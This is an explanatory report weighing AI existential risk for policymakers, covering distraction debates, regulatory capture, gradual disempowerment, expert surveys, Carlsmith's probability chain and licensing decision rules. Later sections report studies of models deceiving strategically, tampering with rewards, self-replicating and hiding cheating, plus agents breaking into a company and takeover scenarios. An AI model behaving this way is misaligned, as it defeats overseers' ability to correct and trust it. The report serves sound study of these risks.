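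The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The table gives the effect of reading headlines about existential risk, in points on each scale. Asterisks mark effects that were not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

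| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines increased people's belief that AI could cause existential harm without reducing their belief that it could cause immediate harm. In the June experiment, all four groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

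Only the fall of 0.42 points in May fits the distraction argument. The fall was about 5 per cent of the scale and, after correction, narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The larger June experiment did not reproduce it, but that experiment had no British participants, so it could not rule out an effect among British readers.

The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far when it cites Hoes and Gilardi's experiments as proof that attention to existential risk does not distract from immediate harms. Participants could rate every danger highly, but legislatures have limited time for debate, and nobody in the experiments was allocating a budget, drafting a bill or lobbying a minister. The experiments also measured the effect of only five headlines, whereas campaigners and journalists have been repeating warnings about existential risk for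 years. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about petitions and support for AI policies, but their article reports results only for perceived capability, likelihood and impact. In September 2026, the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* still treated the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

Later message tests suggest that extinction is unlikely to draw much public attention away from other harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raised concern more. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death and see little connection between extinction and their own lives. But donors and officials, who control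 most of the resources that critics are worried about, may react differently.

### What happened in politics

Swoboda and colleagues looked for distraction in politics and business by dividing the distraction argument into four supposed effects of talk about existential risk: more hype and investment, more power for technology executives, companies steering debate towards the future, and politicians writing laws about future systems. For each effect, they asked whether it was happening, whether such talk had caused it, and whether it would draw effort away from present harms.

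Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument that extinction risk distracts from other harms is largely unsupported. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk but signed several on deepfakes. The paper also cites an analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that search interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown and that organisations working on it were still getting funding. Investment in generative AI had grown almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than fear of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, cleaning training data of bias may do nothing about existential risk.

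This evidence is suggestive at best. ChatGPT increased interest in almost everything to do with AI, so work on bias could have grown, but by less than it would have without the warnings about extinction. A better test would compare agencies or foundations that took up existential risk with similar ones that did not. An official can run a cruder check within their own agency. If the total budget is flat, staff are moving to work on frontier models, and discrimination complaints are taking longer to resolve, crowding out is the likely explanation.

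Other priorities can be neglected even when no one is talking about extinction. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that company-led safety work overlooks addiction to AI systems and loss of skills among people who rely on them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the *Nature* editorial, asks why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks, and the connections between them. That is a fair answer to anyone who wants to drop existential risk altogether, but it doesn't explain how the regulator should assign twenty investigators.

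### Two other reasons to leave extinction aside

Swoboda and colleagues also examine what they call the argument from human frailty. On this view, AI could threaten humanity only through familiar human failings such as recklessness, greed and poor regulation. There are already good reasons to correct those failings, and doing so would also reduce the existential risk, so there is little need to spend much on studying machine takeovers.

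Swoboda and colleagues agree that correcting human failings would reduce many serious risks. But working out which failings matter most may require studying extreme scenarios. Several research teams might each behave sensibly, yet combining their results could produce something dangerous. A defender could call that a human failing too, but if every possible cause counts as one, the premise becomes trivial and no longer helps set priorities. People may also be unable to overcome some of their limitations in time.

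The checkpoints argument is that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous system. They could decline to build it, keep control of its energy and chips, stop short of automating the whole economy, deny it access to weapons, or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints are weak, because a superintelligence could copy itself, manipulate people and break into computer systems. They find declining to build the system more promising, but this requires people to recognise the danger beforehand and cooperate, and none of the leading AI companies joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023.

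Their case against the later checkpoints depends on the system being vastly more capable than people. People might still be able to switch off a dangerous system that is much less capable than that. Either way, the checkpoints argument gives officials little reason to ignore existential risk, because someone has to watch the checkpoints and have the authority to act at them.

Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has a stake in the answer. But the article sets out each argument as numbered premises, which lets readers check the reasoning.

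### Whether the warnings help large companies

Some critics say that extinction warnings help the largest AI companies write rules that keep out competitors. Economists call this regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler, who wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) summarises his reasoning that a company with a lot at stake has a strong incentive to influence a rule, while each consumer has too little at stake to bother. Capture does not require bribery, because regulators often depend on companies for expertise and staff.

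Suppose that complying with a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company that makes $10 billion, but half for a start-up that makes $10 million. The large company might welcome the law even if it did nothing for safety, and sincere campaigners could unknowingly help it pass. In an old story about American alcohol laws, Baptists wanted bars to close on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they could then sell more illegal drink. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists.

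*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades, though they have often turned existing rules to their advantage. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, describe large companies and investors opposing practical controls of any kind. A venture capitalist's manifesto listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" as enemies.

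Capture can also produce too little regulation. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* draws on interviews with 17 experts, who mainly feared that companies would obtain no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals over others. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the interviews as a way for companies to gain influence, and direct advocacy in 13. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* identified 249 cases that fitted patterns of corporate capture in 100 articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and three AI summits. These counts show how often experts and journalists see corporate influence, but not how much it changed the laws.

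The charge is therefore more useful as a test for particular rules than as an objection to all of them. A rule that exempts small developers and makes the largest ones disclose their test results is hard to explain as a barrier to competition. A licence that only three existing companies could afford would deserve more suspicion, even if the danger it addressed were real. Officials can also look at the amendments companies request, since a company trying to block competitors will want costly duties for everyone, while one trying to avoid oversight will want lighter duties for itself.

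### Who sets the priorities

Even without corporate influence, a small and unusual group may be deciding which risks matter. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. The approach combines strong longtermism, total utilitarianism and transhumanism (the view that moving beyond present human biology has value). Bostrom's original definition, they point out, counts both extinction in a nuclear war and a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress as existential catastrophes, though few people would regard the two as equally bad.

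Cremer and Kemp also note that most of the field's members work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and that much of the money comes from very rich donors. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family of moral theories to which utilitarianism belongs. In another, of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of respondents were men. That survey dates from 2007, however, and is weak evidence about the people who work on AI risk today.

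Cremer and Kemp worry that unrepresentative experts will recommend dangerous remedies. Bostrom has argued that preventing some catastrophes might require surveillance everywhere, and an authoritarian government could use that surveillance to stay in power. Cremer and Kemp also criticise Ord for recommending research into safe advanced AI over delaying or stopping its development. They want the field to use a wider range of methods, state its moral assumptions openly and let the public help decide which risks are worth taking.

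Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that a view can be unrepresentative without being wrong, and they expect most people to agree that extinction should be avoided. The case for preventing it doesn't depend on transhumanism either, since even on a person-affecting view, the deaths of everyone now alive matter. Their objection is stronger when experts have to choose between futures in which humanity survives, or decide how much liberty to give up for safety. Citizens' assemblies could help with those choices, although people who are not yet born still could not take part. Public involvement might also lead to stricter rules for AI companies, and Cremer and Kemp think Ord should have considered moratoria, among other measures.

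### How ordinary harms could become existential

The distraction argument assumes that present harms and existential risk compete for the same money. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued that harm from existing systems could make other existential risks worse. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, develops this into the idea of accumulative risk, which she contrasts with a sudden takeover by a superintelligence. In her account, smaller harms weaken society until an event it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. For example, years of manipulation, surveillance and job losses might leave people so distrustful of their government that they ignore its instructions during a major cyberattack.

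*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slow route to catastrophe that needs no triggering event. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on human work. If AI takes over that work, people could lose their influence even if no AI system tries to seize power.

The process might begin when an insurance company replaces its claims staff with AI because a competitor has done so. The staff find worse-paid jobs, which is an ordinary harm. Young people stop training for claims work, so the company would struggle to bring human staff back. As more companies do the same, workers have less to spend, and a strike no longer stops production.

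Falling wages also change whom the government depends on. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century. In an economy with an income of 100, where workers get 60 and owners of capital get 40, a government that taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 20 per cent raises 18 from workers and 8 from owners. If AI then doubles total income to 200 while labour's share falls to 10 per cent, wages fall to 20 and profits rise to 180, so the same tax rates raise 6 from workers and 36 from owners. The government's revenue rises from 26 to 42, but the share that comes from workers falls from more than two-thirds to a seventh.

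Governments extended education and political rights partly because they needed capable workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to everyone else, and those companies can spend their profits on influencing policy and public opinion. Elections might continue, but the government would have less to lose by ignoring voters. If AI also replaced officials and soldiers, people could no longer put pressure on the government by withholding work, taxes or military service. A large majority might then want to reverse the change but have no way to do it, which would make their loss of influence permanent.

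People could interrupt this process at several points. Governments could tax profits more heavily and share out the proceeds, or citizens could own part of the AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay prosperous this way for a long time, but with less and less say over what the economy is for. In worse scenarios, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people can no longer afford necessities.

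Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe only feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, and the conflict could redirect events or even reverse them. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that coordination would be hard, because companies that gain economic power can use it to weaken political resistance, but they don't estimate how likely this is. If Jedlička is right about resistance, it would work best early, while governments still need workers' taxes and strikes still hurt. That is a reason to deal with falling wages and concentrated corporate power before anyone can prove that they threaten humanity.

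Only some present harms lie on such a path. A biased loan algorithm can ruin people's lives, and it deserves attention for that reason alone, even if it does not make society less able to recover from a disaster. If officials called every harm existential, the word would no longer help them set priorities. Kasirzadeh limits the accumulative hypothesis to "critically significant" social risks but does not say where the threshold lies.

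### Measures that serve both aims

Arnold and Toner argue that people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms weaken each other by feuding while industry lobbyists oppose them both. They propose measures that each side could support for its own reasons. Governments need better ways of measuring what AI can do and staff who understand it. They could require independent audits of the systems they buy, and set up a public body that tracks incidents and has the power to investigate them. Companies could be required to disclose their test results and pay for damage caused by unreasonably risky systems.

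Whistleblower protection belongs on the same list. Swoboda and colleagues mention a 2024 complaint to the US securities regulator, in which whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's staff agreements stopped employees from warning regulators about safety risks. The same legal protection would cover an employee who reports a discriminatory product or a model that evades its safeguards.

Efforts to address different harms can share a measure, such as auditing, and still compete for resources. An auditor looking for racial bias needs different tests and expertise from one looking for help with biological weapons, so an audit budget can go mostly to one of them. Carvão and colleagues have built a tool that scores policy proposals on how strongly they emphasise safety, civil rights, competition and other aims. It could help an official spot a bill that promises to serve two aims but provides for only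 one, though it doesn't measure whether a policy works.

| Measure | Effect on present harms | Effect on existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Serves both aims** | | |
| Incident reports | Reveal products that repeatedly hurt people | Give early warning of systems that escape control |
| Independent audits | Can find bias and privacy failures | Can find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards |
| Whistleblower protection | Helps staff expose harmful products | Helps staff expose dangers before release |
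| Liability for developers | Compensates victims and encourages care | Encourages care, but nobody could collect damages after extinction |
| **Serves mainly one aim** | | |
| Caps on training compute | Little direct effect, apart from lower energy use | Could slow the arrival of dangerous abilities |
| Discrimination rules | Protect people seeking jobs, loans or housing | Little direct effect |
| **Sets the aims against each other** | | |
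| Limits on open-weight models | Make outside research harder and strengthen large companies | Make it harder to remove safeguards and misuse models |
| Identity checks and monitoring of users | Reduce privacy and can aid surveillance | Help to catch people seeking weapons |
| One international project for frontier AI | Concentrates power and reduces competition | Could end the race between developers, but raises the risk of a permanent seizure of power |

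## Estimating a risk without a track record

Insurers work out the chance of a house fire by counting past fires. Nobody can count human extinctions, but the time that humanity has survived limits how dangerous nature is likely to be. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. Beckstead and Ord calculate that if natural disasters had a 1-in-500 chance of wiping people out in each century, the chance of surviving all 2,000 would be (1 − 1/500)^2,000, or less than 2 per cent. So unless nature has recently become more dangerous, the natural risk is probably below 1 in 500 a century. This method can't rule out a risk of 1 in 1,000, because humanity would then have had about a 14 per cent chance of lasting this long.

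Humanity's survival is slightly suspect as evidence about extinction risk, because an extinct species could not make the estimate. Other mammals provide a check. The median mammalian species lasts about 2.2 million years, which implies an extinction risk of roughly 1 in 32,000 per century if the rate is constant.

A new technology has no long track record. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years. Even if they carried a 20 per cent risk of extinction per century, humanity would have had an 84 per cent chance of surviving this long, so its survival is compatible with both a high risk and a negligible one. President Kennedy later estimated that the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis had been "somewhere between one out of three and even". The record for AI is even shorter, and it covers weaker systems than the ones people fear.

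People estimating the risk from AI therefore ask experts, multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to a catastrophe, or look for early signs in existing systems.

### Asking experts

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest results of a long-running survey of people who publish at leading AI venues. Respondents answered in December 2024, but the results did not appear until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the median respondent saw a 10 per cent chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 18.3 per cent.

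Earlier surveys gave broadly similar answers. In the 2012 survey that Beckstead and Ord discuss, the median respondent gave an 8 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports AI Impacts figures for 2023 with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The median then doubled in a year, while the mean rose by two percentage points. Some of that change may reflect differences in who replied.

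The estimates also vary very widely around the median. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Hanania points out that a quarter of respondents in the newest survey gave 1 per cent or less and a quarter gave 25 per cent or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

Beckstead and Ord warned against taking such surveys at face value. Expertise in building AI is different from expertise in forecasting its effects on society, and past predictions about AI have a mixed record. The answers measure personal confidence and should not be read as precise estimates of an objective chance. Non-response may also bias the results. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, about 10 per cent. If all non-respondents would have answered 1 per cent, the true mean would be under 3 per cent. This assumption is extreme, and non-respondents could equally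 be more worried than those who replied. Portfolio adds that staff of frontier companies are probably under-represented, because they now publish less at these venues.

The answer can depend heavily on who responds. When organisers put a similar question to the audience before an event on AI risk at Harvard, the mean was 50.5 per cent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that selection might also favour people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve, and finds that the wording of questions has strong effects. In the newest AI Impacts survey, respondents gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. The extinction question looks more robust, since pooling the answers to three versions of it gives a mean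 of 18.2 per cent. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that misunderstandings of the method have led people to underrate it.

Even striking agreement among estimates can be weak evidence. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found such agreement after asking 241 models from 33 developers the survey question. The models were probably repeating published polls from their training data, in which case their answers add no evidence beyond those polls.

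Forecasting panels define their questions more tightly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the views of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, in May and June 2026. One question asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the world's people die within five years. That would mean over 800 million deaths, though it would leave most people alive. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves:

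| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same panel gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds about 24 risks. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of the risks a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But the study's examples of catastrophe include a loss of more than $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause. An official could accurately quote experts who put AI catastrophe at 1 per cent or experts who put it above 10 per cent by 2030.

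Forecasts may also be low because forecasters expect governments to act, in which case they are not an argument against acting. The institute's median expert gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict a model's release on safety grounds by 2030. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

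Forecasters improve by finding out when they were wrong. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 per cent success. Forecasters will soon learn whether this was right, but they get no such feedback on extinction. In an earlier tournament on existential risk, estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 per cent at the 95th, excluding seven people who answered zero.

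People inside AI companies often give higher figures. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction above 10 per cent within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The newspaper's summary changed the timeframe to "this decade", which would leave about four years instead of ten. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 50 per cent, with no timeframe, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. An average of these estimates would be meaningless because their timeframes and conditions differ.

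### Multiplying the steps

Another approach is to divide a catastrophe into steps, estimate each one on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this for AI systems that seek power, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* His six steps all concern the period up to 2070:

| Step, if the earlier ones hold | Probability | Running product |
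|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until all humanity is disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
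| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. The chain is still useful because it shows where two people disagree. Someone who puts the third figure at 80 per cent instead of 40, and accepts the rest, gets 10 per cent overall. The two can then argue about how hard alignment is and leave the other five steps alone.

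Small differences in the probability of each step make a large difference to the final estimate. If all six steps have a probability of 50 per cent, the product is 1.6 per cent. At 80 per cent each it is 26 per cent, and at 90 per cent each it is 53 per cent. The estimate also depends on the number of steps. Someone who won't go above 90 per cent for any step can reach at most 53 per cent with six steps and 35 per cent with ten, even if both chains describe the same events.

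Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also gives the wrong answer if each probability doesn't assume that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and each of six steps has a probability of 90 per cent if it is hard and 50 per cent if it is easy. The average probability of a step is 70 per cent, and multiplying six of those gives 12 per cent. The correct answer is about 27 per cent, the average of 53 per cent (six steps at 90 per cent) and 1.6 per cent (six steps at 50 per cent). It is higher because AI is probably hard to control if the first few steps have happened, which makes the later steps more likely.

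A chain can leave out a necessary step, which makes the risk look too high. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that the collapse of civilisation does not necessarily mean extinction. People live in scattered places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so an AI-driven process that destroyed the world's institutions would still need a way to kill all the survivors. Carlsmith avoids this problem because his chain ends in permanent disempowerment, which people could live through. But his chain covers only one route to catastrophe, so it gives no probability for terrorists using AI to design a pathogen, or for people gradually handing over control to systems that never sought it.

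### Looking for early signs

Researchers can also test whether today's AI systems have the abilities and tendencies that a takeover would require. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) examined 19 such studies for evidence of eight properties, such as strategic deception and the ability to replicate without human help. Three of its authors independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole property, and applied outside the laboratory.

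They concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but the studies have serious weaknesses, so nobody can convert the phrase into a percentage. Strategic deception had the broadest evidence, with seven assessments, although the models may have been following patterns suggested by artificial prompts. Two studies found that models exploited flaws in how researchers scored them, including by tampering with the reward itself. Two studies of self-replication had conflicting results.

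Uuk and colleagues found that the balance of evidence on situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, was slightly negative. Stricter scoring made it strongly negative, and more generous scoring could make it positive. This seems to conflict with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that models often detect when they are being tested. Part of the explanation may be that many of the studies ask models for facts about themselves, which a model could have memorised, whereas recognising a test is a different skill.

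None of the 19 studies showed convincingly that its results would hold in real use. For the most dangerous properties this may never change, because no responsible researcher would release a model to see whether it can take over. The evidence also stops with models from mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured alarming results, so the rating might have been lower with a more neutral sample. However, they argue that the theoretical case for loss of control still stands, because the dangerous behaviour might appear only in more capable systems. That is true, but then weak results from today's systems can hardly count against the theory, so an official should ask its supporters what result would count against it.

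### Whether AI systems would seize power

In the Hinton Lectures of November 2026, Christiano said that the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He defines a takeover as a situation where AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge, and people are no more able to stop them than a private citizen is to stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die, but a takeover that killed nobody would still count. He expects people to be more careful than his estimate assumes, but still considers the risk exceptionally high under realistic policies. He says he has no quantitative model and no class of similar events to calculate from.

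Christiano's argument starts with training. Developers reward models for high scores, and models increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to hide it better. He thinks the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 behaved much as they would in a takeover attempt, although they lacked the ambition to take over and didn't treat people as obstacles.

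Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, from June 2026, disputes the step from ordinary misbehaviour to a takeover. The usual argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all pursue it. Thorstad replies that something can be useful to an agent without the agent doing whatever it takes to get it. He could use the money from a bank robbery, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Defenders of the takeover prediction have to show that many AI agents would want power so badly that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

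Thorstad accepts that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but has no reason to overthrow anyone. The usual examples of worse misalignment come from simple systems, such as an agent that learned to hoard keys instead of opening chests. More capable models have broader training and understand instructions better. In Stuart Russell's thought experiment, a superintelligent system told to cure cancer quickly gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it refused on moral grounds.

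That refusal is weak evidence, because a model that can explain why something is wrong may still do it when cheating earns a higher score, which is the situation in Christiano's examples. Thorstad also asks for evidence about many agents, whereas Carlsmith's fourth step requires only some of them to seek power. If companies run millions of agents, a rare tendency might be enough, unless the other agents help to stop it. But Thorstad is right that cheating on a test is a long way from wanting to rule the world, and Christiano's coin flip depends on models getting from one to the other quickly. Sharing Thorstad's doubts should lower the estimate, but not to zero, since cutting Carlsmith's fourth step from 65 per cent to 10 per cent still leaves an overall risk of 0.8 per cent.

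Other critics think such probabilities shouldn't guide policy at all. An essay in Breakthrough Journal objects to debates about "p(doom)", slang for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe. Its two writers, who say they have no special expertise in AI, argue that every high-profile incident occurred while developers were testing a model's limits. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards and given the agents impossible tasks. The writers want governments to concentrate on plausible catastrophes, such as an AI-enabled nuclear war, which would be horrific even if humanity survived it. That is a sensible place to start, but tests are meant to reveal problems before customers encounter them, and OpenAI's agents broke into a real company.

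In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, former OpenAI safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf objects that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. In the same article, Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, says that making a deadly virus takes far more than a design, because one step in the wrong order or at the wrong temperature can ruin it. People can test claims about particular steps, like Xing's, much more easily than a single probability of AI takeover, because a 50% forecast is compatible with either outcome.

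The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that human extinction from AI is too unlike anything in history for past events to guide an estimate. They also argued that governments should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that this principle would rule out many existing laws, and that governments already regulate pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. He also thinks the separate steps that could lead to extinction have precedents, since machines have surpassed people at chess, companies often fail to serve the public interest, and invasive species have wiped out native ones. These comparisons show that each step can happen, but they don't yield a probability. If a hundred invasions wiped out ten native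 species, that would not mean AI has a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity.

Tokson argues more convincingly that uncertainty is no reason to wait. As Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh say of geoengineering, doing nothing about an available technology is also a decision.

### Deciding without an agreed number

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to license a new frontier model (the figures here are invented). With a full licence, the model would speed up medical research and save 100,000 lives in its first year. A restricted licence would confine it to approved laboratories with isolated servers and outside monitoring. This would save 50,000 lives and cut the risk of extinction to a hundredth of its level under a full licence. The regulator could also refuse a licence for a year, which would save nobody and, for now, add no risk.

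The regulator can't simply insert the 10 per cent from the AI Impacts survey, because that figure covers all future AI. Spread evenly over 200 frontier models, it would come to 1 in 2,000 for each, which can serve as the pessimist's estimate here. A moderate adviser says 1 in 20,000 and a sceptic says 1 in 2 million. With eight billion people alive, and leaving out future generations, the expected lives saved minus lives lost are:

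| Estimate of the risk from a full licence | Full licence | Restricted licence | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic: 1 in 2 million | +96,000 | +50,000 | 0 |
| Moderate: 1 in 20,000 | −300,000 | +46,000 | 0 |
| Pessimist: 1 in 2,000 | −3.9 million | +10,000 | 0 |

**Expected value** requires the regulator to decide how much to trust each adviser. If all three get equal weight, the full licence loses about 1.4 million lives on average and the restricted licence saves about 35,000, so the regulator should choose the restricted one. The pessimist's estimate largely determines this result. A full licence does more harm than good once the risk exceeds 1 in 80,000, so even if the risk is otherwise zero, a 2.5 per cent chance that the pessimist is right is enough to reject it. This is a milder form of the fanaticism found in arguments about the far future.

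**Precaution** means acting against a serious threat before anyone has proved it, often by requiring the developer to show that the model is safe. Beckstead and Ord would first ask whether the threat is scientifically plausible. Uuk and colleagues think weak evidence of a catastrophic danger justifies gathering better evidence, without dismissing the danger or raising an alarm. A precautionary regulator would therefore reject the full licence and might grant the restricted one while evaluators study the model. But the principle doesn't determine how much evidence is enough, and refusing a licence also does harm, in this case to patients who would otherwise have lived.

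**Maximin**, which Tokson recommends for risks of this kind, means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome under either licence is extinction, while the worst outcome of refusal is the deaths of 100,000 people the model could have saved. Maximin therefore favours refusal, even if the risk is one in a trillion. Tokson avoids this by limiting the rule to "nontrivial" risks, but the regulator then still needs a rough probability. And if a rival might build the same model anyway, extinction is the worst outcome of every option, so maximin gives no reason to prefer one.

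**Robust choice** means choosing an option that does acceptably well whichever adviser is right. Here that is the restricted licence, which saves lives in every row of the table. The regulator can grant it without deciding which adviser is right, but must be confident that the restrictions work. If they cut the risk only to a tenth, the restricted licence would still save 10,000 lives on the moderate estimate but lose 350,000 on the pessimist's. Refusal would then be the safer choice, unless the regulator had good reason to dismiss the pessimist. The developer should therefore have to produce evidence that the restrictions work before getting the licence, for example by letting outside teams try to break them.

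## How much progress to give up for safety

The regulator in the licensing example only had to compare lives with other lives. Most precautions cost money or delay benefits, so officials also need a way to weigh those losses against a lower risk of death. Departments of transport and the environment already use one to decide whether a safer road junction is worth building.

### The price of a small risk

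The value of a statistical life is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of dying. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain that agencies estimate this value by asking people or by observing their choices, such as the extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

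At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth 0.01 × $10 million, or $100,000 a person. That is more than a year's output per person in the United States, which is about $85,000.

The $100,000 figure stretches the method, because it applies a price for tiny risks to a risk a hundred times larger. Hardly anyone could pay $10 million to escape certain death. Multiplying $10 million by 330 million Americans gives $3,300 trillion, more than a hundred times what the country produces in a year, so the country could not actually pay that. The method also measures only what people would give for their own safety, so it doesn't count the fact that extinction, unlike a road accident, leaves no children, colleagues or country to carry on. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones models a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain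 death of 10 per cent of people, since each person's risk is the same. He acknowledges that many people feel the two are different, which could justify more caution than his results suggest.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asks how long people should run an AI system that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but might kill everyone. He values a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times an average American's yearly consumption. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1 per cent, the expected loss from running the system for another year is worth 1 per cent of six years' consumption, or 6 per cent of one year's. That is less than the 10 per cent gain, so people should run it. At a 2 per cent risk the loss rises to 12 per cent, and they should never switch it on. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

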